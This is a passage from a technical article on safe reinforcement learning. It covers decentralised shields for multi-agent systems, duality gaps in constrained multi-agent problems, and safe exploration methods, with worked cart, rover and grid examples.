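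The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues use a satisfiability (SAT) solver. One set of true-or-false variables records which split each state uses, and another records which actions each observation permits. The constraints require a split for every state, remove the actions that each chosen split rules out, and keep at least one action for every observation. The largest reported problem had about 26 million variables, and splitting the shield took 273 seconds on a laptop. That time excludes computing the centralised shield, which often takes much longer.

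### What limited sight and memory cost

The first of the two new test environments, Nearby-Obs, is a set of four mazes in which an agent sees another agent only within two cells. This case is easy because agents that can't see each other are at least three cells apart, so they can't collide in one step and every movement is safe. All the states that look alike permit the same actions, and even an arbitrary choice of splits can succeed.

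In the paper's main comparison maze, with random starting positions, trained agents without shields committed an average of 113.4 violations over 100 episodes, while shielded agents committed none. Average return was 5.6 without a shield, 45.0 with the SAT-based shield and 61.8 with a centralised shield. But the shields didn't make every maze learnable. In another maze, all versions had a return of −49.0, although only the unshielded agents collided.

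The second environment, Flashlight, is harder. Agents see only adjacent cells and must move at every step. Each has a flashlight that can reveal the other agent up to five cells away. The light lasts one step and then takes several steps to recharge. When it is off, an agent must choose a move that is safe wherever the other agent might be. One solution is a one-way system in which no two cells lead to the same cell, but this gives the agents very little freedom.

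Melcer and colleagues therefore also let each agent's list depend on its previous observations. An agent that has just seen the other can use that information for a step or two after its light goes off. The table gives average returns on a 6×6 grid with random starts.

| Recharge time | No memory | One step of memory | Two steps of memory | Centralised shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
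|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

All three decentralised shields prevented every collision, but they differ in how much useful behaviour they block. Remembering earlier observations helps more when the flashlight takes longer to recharge. With a recharge time of 5, one step of memory closes about three-quarters of the gap between the memoryless and centralised shields.

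The unshielded agents also show why average return is a poor guide to safety. With recharge times of 5 and 6, they had the highest returns in the table while colliding about five times per 100 episodes. The penalty for a collision was only 30 points, compared with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. Across the experiments, unshielded agents committed hundreds of thousands of violations during training.

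A centralised shield doesn't always lead to better learning. On a 10×10 grid with a recharge time of 2, agents with one step of memory averaged 57.2, compared with 16.9 for agents under a centralised shield, although the centralised result varied widely between runs. Melcer and colleagues suggest a possible reason when discussing another task. A centralised shield may permit an action at one moment and block it the next because of something the agent can't see, so the rules seem to the agent to change at random. A decentralised shield always permits the same actions for the same observations.

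### Tracking what the shield itself might remember

A fixed number of remembered observations may not be enough, and no algorithm can always work out how many an agent needs. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) instead have each agent track every situation that could fit its history.

Their simplest example has two agents that see nothing, so a memoryless shield would have to give each agent one fixed list of allowed actions for every step. No such lists are safe. But the designer can write down a sequence of three safe positions that takes both agents to their targets. If the agents start in known positions and move in step, each one can follow its part by counting its moves.

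For cases where the agents do see something, Yang and Yoshida let the designer write a small program that describes which states may come next. A compiler turns it into a global shield that reads the true state and has its own memory. Each agent's local shield then tracks the set of situations the global shield could be in, given what that agent has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. This set is similar to the belief support from the single-agent case, but it also includes the shield's memory.

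The method handles differing observations, but a local shield can end up permitting no action. Yang and Yoshida tested it on small grids with agents that chose at random from their permitted actions. A cautious program applied one rule in all situations, while a flexible program had a separate branch for each combination of observations. These results are for a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles.

| Agents | How far each sees | Runs where the flexible shield failed | All targets reached, flexible | All targets reached, cautious |
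|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 92.9% | 5.1% |
| 2 | nothing | 32.5% | 29.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2.2% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41.4% | 25.6% | 0.6% |

Neither shield allowed any collisions, while unshielded agents collided in 72.7% of runs with two agents and 96.9% with three. The cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept agents where they were. The flexible one let them move far more but sometimes ran out of safe options.

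A safety rule is realizable if some permitted action exists in every situation that can arise. When the flexible shield fails, that condition doesn't hold, and the designer still has to decide what the agent does next. Zero collisions in these runs is therefore weaker than a hard guarantee. The SAT-based method avoids this problem by producing no shield if any list would be empty. Yang and Yoshida can also detect the problem in advance by running their shield through PRISM, a program that computes the lowest and highest failure probabilities over all policies. For the two blind agents, the highest probability was zero for both collisions and shield failures.

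### Promises between agents

An agent can often do more if it knows what the others won't do. In an assume-guarantee contract, each agent makes promises and relies on the promises of the others. If cart 2 promises always to wait at the junction, cart 1 can safely go.

Brorholt and colleagues use promises in a fixed order. Their main example is a line of ten cars in which the designer controls every car except the leader. Each controlled car sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The safety rule requires every gap to stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Cars that crash stop permanently.

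A car in the middle of a line can't guarantee a safe gap to the car ahead on its own, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to keep up. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe gap without relying on any other car. The next car's shield can then rely on that guarantee to provide its own, and so on up the line. No guarantee depends on a later one, so the proof isn't circular.

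The promises also make the shields much easier to compute. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a centralised shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and the decentralised one took 3 seconds. With the original limit, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

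In the other example, ten chemical production units pass material to one another, and each unit sees only its own tank level and a shared timer. Under the overall rule, no tank may overflow and the last two may not run dry. One of those two can't keep its tank from running dry if the units supplying it run out. The designer therefore requires every unit to guarantee that its tank won't run dry, which is stricter than the original rule. Computing the shields took less than a second.

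Promises can also help agents learn. Brorholt and colleagues trained the chemical units one at a time, in an order based on which units affect which others. The lowest cost this achieved was 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy controlling all the units and 291 for unshielded agents trained with a standard multi-agent method. In the car experiment, however, the best unshielded policy had a cost of 16,854, compared with 26,435 for the shielded cars. Cost depended on the gaps between cars, and the unshielded cars lowered it by driving very close together, which risked crashes.

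This method handles differing observations if each agent sees the exact values of some variables. Each agent's local shield treats an observation as unsafe if any state that fits it is unsafe. But the shields have no memory, and the method doesn't cover noisy sensors. The designer also has to find suitable promises and put them in order. The method rounds the cars' speeds and distances to a finite grid, whereas distributed barrier functions divide responsibility when such quantities are continuous.

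Some tasks have no natural order, because each agent needs to rely on the others. Promises that depend on each other in this way may guarantee nothing. Suppose each cart promises not to cause a crash as long as the other keeps its promise. If both carts go, they crash, and each is excused because the other broke its promise.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by checking all the promises together. For each promise, they add a small automaton to the environment model that records whether the agent has broken it. They then repeatedly remove every state where some promise is broken, or where no set of separate action lists keeps the system inside the remaining states. They certify the contract if the starting state remains and the promises together imply the overall safety rule.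 The promises hold at the start, and every permitted joint action preserves all of them for another step, so no promise can be the first to fail.

In the Pressure Plate test, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Under the safety rule, the runner must always have a way back until the task is finished. Without promises, the runner has to assume that the others may step off their plates at any time, so it can never go through a door. If the others promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, it can cross safely.

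In three of the six test environments, including Pressure Plate, ordinary separate shields couldn't enforce the chosen rule, because each list had to be safe against anything the other agents might do. Certified contracts existed for all six. Where ordinary shields existed, contracts raised the reward towards that of a shielded central controller. These results come from three training runs for each setting.

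Adalat and colleagues certified 22 of 12,001 possible contracts in the car environment and 390 of 4,097 in a foraging task. During training, a selection algorithm tries different certified contracts and favours those that bring higher rewards. The agents change contracts only between episodes, so they need to agree on the next one but don't have to communicate while acting.

A contract still can't let both carts keep "Go" on their lists, because every combination of listed actions must be safe. This restriction needn't lower the best achievable reward. When all agents see the state, there is always a best safe policy that picks one joint action in each state, and lists containing only each agent's part of that action permit the policy. Adalat and colleagues prove that their method can recover such a policy if the certified contracts include one that allows it.

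This reasoning depends on every agent knowing which list applies. Adalat and colleagues assume that each agent can work out its own list from the current contract and what it has observed, so their method decentralises action but does not solve the problem of differing observations. Like all the methods here, it assumes that the agents obey their shields. An agent that ignores its promise can make the others' permitted actions unsafe.

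### What messages restore

Instant and reliable messages remove both difficulties. If agents share every observation before acting, they have the same belief support, and an engineer can treat them as a single agent. If they also agree on their next actions, they can take any joint action that a centralised shield permits. The cart with the more urgent job could then cross the junction first.

The remaining problem is that the numbers of joint actions and possible states grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions. Some methods therefore let only nearby agents communicate. Brorholt and colleagues describe one that merges the shields of agents as they approach each other, but it checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it doesn't guarantee safety beyond that.

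Some of the uncertainty returns when messages arrive late. Suppose cart 2 reports that it is at rest five cells from the junction. Like the cart in the earlier examples, it can raise its speed by 1 at each step, up to a maximum of 2. It could therefore move one cell in one step, three in two steps and five in three. If the message arrives three steps late, cart 2 could already be at the junction, so cart 1 can no longer rely on the message to decide that crossing is safe.

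In the theory of decentralised control, each extra step of possible communication delay makes some previously possible tasks impossible. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, the existence of suitable controllers is undecidable, just as it is with no communication. A controller designed for long delays also works with shorter ones if it only has to keep the system safe, but not in general if the system must also avoid getting stuck.

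Lost messages needn't cause a crash, but they can stop the carts from making progress. Suppose both carts wait by default, and cart 1 may go only after receiving permission from cart 2. Once cart 2 has sent permission, it must keep waiting, whether or not the message arrives. If the message is lost, both carts wait. If cart 1 crosses but its reply confirming this is lost, cart 2 could wait forever. A permission that expires at an agreed time solves this, as long as the carts' clocks agree and cart 1 can always clear the junction before the deadline.

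This protocol works because waiting is safe. In Flashlight, where standing still is a violation, the agents would need another way to stay safe until a message gets through.

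## Do limits on expected cost survive partial observation and independent agents?

The shields in the last two sections try to rule out every failure, and they often give up a lot of useful behaviour to do it. A limit on expected cost asks only that the average total cost stay at or below a chosen number d. Engineers write this as a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), which adds a cost c and the limit d to an ordinary MDP:

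maximise E[sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[sum of γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives each step less weight than the one before. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 rather than to infinity. But discounting also means that an accident late in a run adds little to the total cost.

### Turning a limit into a price

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short route between the shelves or a long one around them. The short route earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0.10, and the long route earns 6 at an expected cost of 0.02. The limit on expected cost is 0.05. A robot that always takes the same route has to take the long one, and earns 6. A robot that picks the short route at random in 37.5% of runs averages a cost of 0.05 and a reward of 7.5, the highest average reward possible within the limit.

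An algorithm can find this policy by charging for cost instead of forbidding it. The Lagrangian is a score that subtracts a price λ for each unit of cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = reward(π) − λ (cost(π) − d).

The short route scores higher when the penalty weight is below 50, and the long route scores higher when it is above 50. At 50, both score 7.5, which equals the best reward within the limit.

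For any constrained problem, an engineer can find the best score at each penalty rate and take the lowest of these scores. This lowest score is never less than the best reward achievable within the limit, because a policy that respects the limit is never penalized. The difference between the two is the duality gap, which is zero for this robot.

A primal-dual algorithm relies on the duality gap being zero. It alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty per unit of cost and adjusting that penalty, raising it when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Each policy update is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But even with no gap, individual policies along the way may break the limit. As the penalty moves back and forth across 50, the robot switches between always taking the short route and always taking the long one, and only the average of these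 policies has a cost of 0.05.

The gap is zero for any single agent that sees the whole state, as long as some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares. The average ν of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of a third policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) divided by the total of ν for that state. The set of occupation measures is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Maximising a weighted sum over a convex set, subject to limits on other weighted sums, leaves no gap.

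Paternain, Chamon and colleagues gave a general version of this result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). They also showed that restricting policies to those a neural network can represent leaves only a small duality gap, if the network can closely approximate any policy.

### One agent that sees only part of the state

This argument still holds under partial observation. An agent knows its own history of observations and actions, so an engineer can treat that history as the state. An average of occupation measures is still the occupation measure of some policy, so the duality gap stays at zero. But the number of possible histories grows without limit, which makes this approach difficult.

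In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) replace the history with a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations. They treat each window as a state in an ordinary constrained MDP and run a primal-dual algorithm on that MDP. The question is how much the discarded history would have changed the agent's choices.

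Their answer depends on an assumption called filter stability. Under this assumption, when two agents with different beliefs about the state take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs shrinks to at most 1 − κ times what it was, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. Distance here means total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. After l shared steps, anything that happened earlier can change the belief by at most (1 − κ)ˡ.

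If every reward and cost lies between 0 and 1, a policy's total reward or cost in the window model then differs from its true total by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors add up over the run. The other appears because a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions about the next observation, and so about future value, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ).

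With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 200 × 0.5ˡ, which first falls below 0.1 at 11 remembered steps. The table also counts the full windows for an agent with five possible observations and four actions, as in the paper's experiments.

| Remembered steps l | Error bound δ(l) | Number of full windows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 11 | 0.098 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |

At this κ, a four-step window gives no useful guarantee, because the limit it guarantees is no lower than 10, which no total can exceed anyway. An eleven-step window gives a good guarantee, but there are 10¹⁵ such windows, and no computer could update each one separately in every round of training, as the algorithm requires.

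The engineer can make sure the true cost stays within the limit by training with a stricter one, d − δ(l). In the experiments d was 0.692, so with κ = 0.5 and 11 remembered steps the stricter limit would be about 0.594. With eight steps it would be negative, and no policy could meet it. Zaccaria and colleagues didn't assume they knew κ for their test environment, so their main experiments used the original limit of 0.692. The proof then allows the true cost to exceed the limit by up to δ(l), plus any error from training.

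Filter stability fails when something the agent saw long ago still matters. If a robot sees at the start which of two corridors is blocked, and nothing it sees later reveals this, a robot that remembers only a short window of observations permanently loses the information.

The paper's test environment, a 7 × 7 grid in which an agent that reaches the goal stays there, doesn't meet the one-step form of the assumption either. An agent that has just started knows it is at the far edge, while one that has read "goal" many times in a row is almost certain it is at the goal. If both then take the same action and receive the same observation, their beliefs still barely overlap, so no fixed κ above zero works for every pair of histories. This example does not rule out a weaker assumption that covers several steps at a time, and Zaccaria and colleagues point out that their results extend to that assumption.

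In the grid, the agent has to reach the goal while limiting its visits to unsafe cells. Its moves are unreliable, and it receives one of five readings ("safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal"), which is drawn at random 10% of the time. With full observation, the best reward at the cost limit was 4.162. With only these readings, a solver that tracked the full belief instead of a window found an approximate optimum of 3.426, about 18% lower. A longer window can't recover this loss, because it comes from the missing information.

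The window method's average reward and average cost came close to their targets during training, and longer windows brought them closer. These tests covered windows of up to four steps and used exact values computed from the model, so they show the effect of forgetting but not of learning from limited data.

The guarantee limits the expected cost averaged over all the policies that training produces. Some of those policies, including the last, may exceed the limit if others stay below it. If an operator picks one of the policies at random before each run, as Zaccaria and colleagues did to evaluate their algorithm, the expected cost equals that average. But most operators would deploy the final policy, which has no such guarantee.

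### Agents that make separate random choices

For a single agent, partial observation makes a limit on expected cost harder to enforce and lowers the reward, but penalizing cost still works in principle. With several agents, this penalty can fail even when every agent observes the full state.

Suppose the two carts from the previous section reach the junction and each has only one chance to cross. The designer wants each cart to cross alone in at least half of all runs. This can be written as one cost limit per cart. A run has cost 1 if that cart fails to cross alone and 0 otherwise, and the average cost must be at most 1/2.

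A shared coin solves the problem. On heads cart 1 goes, on tails cart 2 goes, and each crosses alone exactly half the time. Now suppose the carts have no shared coin, so cart 1 goes with probability p and cart 2 independently goes with probability q. They need

p(1 − q) ≥ 1/2 and q(1 − p) ≥ 1/2.

The first condition requires p to be at least 1/2 and q to be at most 1/2. The second requires p to be at most 1/2 and q to be at least 1/2. Both probabilities must therefore be exactly 1/2, but then each cart crosses alone in only a quarter of runs and they crash in another quarter, so no independent policies meet the limits.

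Without a shared coin flip, the carts' possible results do not form a convex set. If cart 1 always has right of way, the two probabilities of crossing alone are (1, 0). If cart 2 always has it, they are (0, 1). A convex set would also contain the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), but the carts can achieve that only with a shared coin flip.

We can't detect the problem by putting a penalty on each failure, because whatever the penalties are, the best score is at least as good as that of a team that meets both limits. If the penalties are equal, giving one cart permanent right of way scores exactly as well as the shared coin would. If one cart's failure has the higher penalty, giving that cart permanent right of way scores even better.

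Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such gaps occur in general for teams with a product policy, in which each agent randomises independently of the others. All their agents see the full state and work towards the same goal. For two agents, the occupation measure of a product policy must satisfy

ν(s, a₁, a₂) × ν(s) = ν(s, a₁) × ν(s, a₂),

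where leaving out an action means adding up over all its values. This condition multiplies unknowns together, so the set of allowed measures is no longer convex, and Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for the resulting problem.

This difficulty comes from combining cost limits with multiple agents. A single agent with cost limits can solve a linear programme. A team that sees the state and has no cost limits always has a best policy that is deterministic, so its members can agree on it in advance. With cost limits, a team may need to randomise, and its members may need to do so together.

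In the main example, two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1. Safety scores must stay above a minimum, which is equivalent to keeping costs below a limit.

| Choices | Reward | Safety score A | Safety score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| both choose 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both choose 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| they differ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discount factor is 1/2, so 1 point at every step adds up to 2. Each safety score has to total at least 1/8. With a shared coin, the agents can always match and earn the full 2. If they randomise independently, they do best when each chooses 0 with probability 1/4. Both then choose 0 in 1/16 of cases, which gives score A exactly the required 1/8, and both choose 1 in 9/16. The total reward is 2 × 10/16 = 5/4, so the duality gap is 2 − 5/4 = 3/4.

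Lagrange multipliers fail in this example because, whatever their values, the best response is for both agents always to choose 0 or for both always to choose 1, and either choice leaves one safety score at zero. Chen and colleagues prove that an exact primal-dual algorithm violates a limit at every iteration. Averaging its policies, which worked for the single robot, would help only if the agents could draw the same policy from the list before each run.

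One part of their general bound on the violation shrinks as training continues. The other part is 2Δ, where Δ is the duality gap, and training does not remove it. Because this is only an upper bound, a team with a gap may still respect its limits, but longer training doesn't guarantee that it will.

The size of the gap also depends on what information the policies may use. Chen and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the current state. If the two agents may also use a shared clock, both can choose 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step. The clock lets them coordinate as the shared coin did, so they always match, earn the full reward of 2, and collect a total of 1 on each safety score. A clock can't help the two carts, because they have only one decision to make.

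Chen and colleagues also test an algorithm that doesn't use Lagrange multipliers. At each step, it checks whether the team is breaking a limit. If so, every agent changes its policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, they all try to increase the reward. In the example above, the algorithm gets close to the best independent policy from suitable starting points. But it fails in a second example, where the agents have to match almost all the time and earn reward only when both choose 0. If their starting probabilities of choosing 0 add up to 1, each update preserves that sum, and their safety score never exceeds 1, which is below the required 1.8. The primal-dual algorithm solves this second example in one iteration. Neither algorithm is safe to use on every team, and an engineer may not know in advance which kind of problem a team has.

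### A theorem that seems to rule out the gap

A year earlier, in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) had stated a theorem that there is no duality gap for cooperative teams, even when the agents observe different things. The theorem covers discounted costs, finitely many actions and bounded constraint costs. They stress that the agents randomise independently, "without any *common randomness*".

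The example from Chen and colleagues doesn't quite contradict this theorem, because Khan and Subramanian let agents use their whole history, which includes the time. The two-cart example does contradict it. Each cart has two actions, the costs are 0 or 1, and the run ends after one decision, so using history doesn't help.

The gap remains even when independent carts can meet the limits with room to spare. Suppose each cart must cross alone in at least 20% of runs, and the goal is to maximize the share of runs in which exactly one cart crosses. Carts that share a coin flip can achieve this in every run. Independent carts do best when one crosses with probability of about 0.55 and the other with probability of about 0.45, which succeeds in about 51% of runs. The upper bound from Lagrange multipliers is still 100%, so the gap is about 49 percentage points.

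The proof fails for independent policies because it uses a minimax theorem, which requires both a convex set of policies and a score that behaves well under averaging. Independent policies don't meet both requirements at once. For example, the policies "only cart 1 goes" and "only cart 2 goes" can be averaged in two ways. Tossing a coin to pick one gives a policy that is not independent, so it falls outside the set. Averaging each cart's own probability of going gives p = q = 1/2, which stays inside the set but scores worse than the average of the two original policies' scores.

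Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, take a different position from their earlier paper. They write that independent randomisation generally gives a non-convex set of occupation measures, so a duality gap may exist. They then enlarge the set of policies to include joint mixtures, in which the team makes one random draw before the run to assign a policy to every agent. The occupation measures of joint mixtures form a convex set, which restores the argument that works for a single agent. The two results are compatible if the theorem applies to teams with shared randomness and the gap applies to teams without it.

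They also prove that a team with a shared draw needs no other randomness, because it can achieve any result of random individual policies by using the draw to choose among deterministic ones. Without a shared draw, a team can achieve the same results whether each agent randomises at every step or privately picks a complete plan at the start, but neither method can reproduce the effect of a shared draw.

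Shared randomness is often easy to provide. The designer can load the same list of random numbers into both carts before they leave the depot, so they need no messages at the junction. A traffic light that changes at random would also work. But the limits now depend on both carts staying at the same place in the list. If cart 2 skips one number, the carts' choices become independent from then on, and they crash in a quarter of runs.

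Shared randomness removes the duality gap but not the difficulty of computing a policy. Khan and Subramanian show that, if the number of possible observations is finite, a team with shared randomness is equivalent to a single imaginary coordinator that sees only what every agent sees. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a table listing an action for each private history the agent might have.

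The number of prescriptions grows extremely fast. Suppose each agent has five possible private observations and four actions. At the first step, each agent has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible prescriptions. By the second step, an agent can have 100 private histories, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ prescriptions, or about 10⁶⁰. Even without cost limits and over a fixed number of steps, finding the best policy for a team with partial observation is NEXP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

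### Keeping to the limits during training

Primal-dual methods aim to meet the limits eventually or on average. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) designed MACPO (*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*) to meet them at every iteration. The agents update their policies one at a time, and each accounts for the changes made before it. Each agent may change its policy only slightly, so the change in cost can be bounded and the team kept within its limits. Gu and colleagues prove that if the first joint policy meets every limit, all later ones do too, and the team's reward never falls.

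This guarantee doesn't need a zero duality gap, because it covers steady improvement within the limits rather than reaching the best possible policy. But its assumptions are demanding. Every agent must see the full state, and the algorithm must have exact values for how much each change of action would affect reward and cost. The algorithm must also control the largest change of policy in any state. Each cost may depend only on the state and one agent's own action, so the designer can assign a cost to a collision only after it appears in the state. Finally, someone must supply a joint policy that already meets the limits, and no such policy exists for two independent carts that must each cross alone half the time.

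The practical version of MACPO keeps the one-at-a-time updates, the cost limits and the small steps. It replaces the exact quantities with estimates from sampled runs, approximates the effects of a policy change with simple functions, and limits the average change in policy instead of the largest. These approximations can produce a policy that breaks a limit, so the guarantee for every iteration does not carry over. When a limit is broken, a recovery step reduces the cost before the algorithm resumes improving the reward. An engineer using this version has to measure the cost of each new policy, just as with a primal-dual method.

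## Can agents still learn safely in a world they neither know nor fully see?

Measuring how much harm a new policy causes requires running it, and the run itself may cause that harm. Safe exploration aims to make these runs safe too. A shield built from a correct model makes them safe, but whoever writes the model has to know the dangers in advance.

Suppose a robot finds a lever it has never pulled. In one possible world the lever opens a useful door, and in another it drops the robot down a shaft. The two worlds look identical until the robot pulls the lever, so any learning method pulls it with the same probability in both. If the designer allows at most a 1% chance of a fall in the bad world, the robot will leave the door shut at least 99% of the time in the good one.

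Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a version of this limit for rewards. In each of T successive situations, their learner can abstain and get nothing, or commit and get a reward that is at most 1 but can be hugely negative. It learns about the reward only by committing. In the hard case, every situation is at distance T from any familiar one, and there are two possible worlds. The reward for committing is always 1 in the good world and always 1 − LT in the bad one, where L limits how fast rewards change with distance. A learner that never commits loses T in the good world, and one that ever commits loses at least LT − 1 in the bad world. If a fair coin picks the world, the expected loss is at least the smaller of T/2 and (LT − 1)/2. With L = 1 and 100 situations, every learner has an expected loss of at least 49.5 compared with one that knows which world it is in.

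A designer therefore has to give the learner some knowledge before its first step. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this knowledge in general terms as an uncertain model, which lists every state an action might lead to next. If all of these states are safe, the actual next state is too. Most methods require more specific knowledge.

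### Being able to return

Standard exploration methods assume that an agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake, which isn't true of a helicopter that can crash. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead restricts the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return. If an operator recalled the agent at a random moment, it would need a plan that gets it home with at least a chosen probability, such as 98%. The agent's prior knowledge is a set of possible maps and their probabilities.

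The same return plan has to work for every possible map. Suppose a rover can drive into a valley with two exits, one of which is a trap, and each is equally likely to be the trap. A safe exit certainly exists, but the rover doesn't know which one it is, so its chance of getting home is 50%.

Averaging the maps would hide such risks. If a lift out of the valley either always works or never does, with equal probability, the averaged map shows it working half the time. A planner using this map would treat retrying as a way out.

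Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their requirement is NP-hard, even though the agent always sees its own state. They turn a logical formula into a route home with one stage per clause. Each stage has three gates, and a gate opens only if its part of the clause is true. A complete route exists in some possible map exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula.

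The algorithm avoids this difficulty by using a stricter test that ordinary planning methods can handle. The test penalises moves whose outcome is uncertain. The agent stays as safe as required but may reject some safe policies. In a simulation, a rover explored 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) |
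|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to be certain of returning couldn't explore at all.

In this simulation the terrain is uncertain, but the rover always knows its own position. If it didn't, the return plan would have to work from every place the rover might be. The rover would also have to recognise home on arrival, which it can't do if a ledge on the crater's rim looks the same as its landing pad. Junges and colleagues' method can find plans that work from every possible position, but it needs a list of possible transitions, which an agent exploring an unknown world doesn't have.

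### Growing a safe set

A learner can also start from a few states that are certainly safe and work outwards, if danger changes gradually from one state to the next. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call their version SafeMDP. The agent measures a safety signal that must stay at or above a threshold h. It counts a new state s as safe if some state s′ in its current safe set satisfies

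l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lowest signal at s′ that fits the measurements, d is the distance between the states and L is the fastest rate at which the signal can change. The agent must also be able to reach s and get back through states it has already proved safe.

Suppose a rover moves along a row of cells one metre apart, with h = 0 and L = 1 per metre.

| Where the rover measures | Lowest possible signal there | Furthest cell proved safe |
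|---|---|---|
| cell 0 | 2.5 | cell 2 |
| cell 2 | 1.5 | cell 3 |
| cell 3 | 0.7 | cell 3 |
| cell 3, after more measurements | 1.1 | cell 4 |

The proof is by induction, and *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same argument. If the true signal at s′ is at least l(s′), then the signal at s is at least l(s′) − L × d(s, s′), and so at least h. Each safe set therefore leads to another. The whole run is safe as long as every confidence interval contains the true value, which holds with a probability the designer chooses. Turchetta and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually explores everything it can safely reach this way, up to a chosen measurement tolerance. The agent never finds a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

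In a test on elevation data from a 120 × 70 metre area of Mars, a rover using SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area within 525 measurements. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck, and one that ignored the safety signal attempted an unsafe move. The researchers used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, aiming for safety at each step instead of over the whole run. The wider intervals needed for the full guarantee would have made the rover more cautious.

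SafeMDP works only if the outcome of every action is known exactly. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) replaces this requirement with analogies between situations. For example, a tightrope walker can practise on a rope near the ground, because the same step has the same effect on a high rope. The agent learns unknown, random dynamics and stays safe throughout training with high probability. It is given a safe set, a bound on how much any two situations differ, and a list of the actions that are immediately dangerous, but it must learn which of the other actions lead to danger later.

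Both methods need to know which state a measurement describes. If the rover's position estimate can be wrong by up to e metres, both the place it measured and the place it is heading for may be off by that much. A safe version of the test is then

l(s′) − L × (d(s, s′) + 2e) ≥ h,

where the distance now comes from the estimated positions. With e = 0.5, the measurement at cell 0 proves only cell 1 safe, instead of cells 1 and 2. The guarantee survives, but the rover explores less.

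This correction works only if nearby estimates imply nearby states. Wet and dry floors may look identical to a camera, although only the dry one is safe to drive on. If an engineer treated each image as a state, the distance between the two floors would be zero, and no finite L could account for the difference in danger.

### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

Sometimes the designer already has a cautious policy that works, perhaps from a simulator or old data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback in an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback. The learner may take the action only if the total is below the limit.

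Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4. If the pessimistic estimate is 7, the total is 11, so the fallback takes over. After more training, the learned model may be accurate enough to lower the estimate to 5. The total is then 9, so the learner can try the same action.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The learner's total shortfall in reward relative to the best safe policy also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve and that dynamics, rewards and costs change no faster than known rates. The unknown dynamics must be regular enough to learn from limited data, with a known bound on their complexity. The fallback must also meet the limit under every model consistent with what is known at the start.

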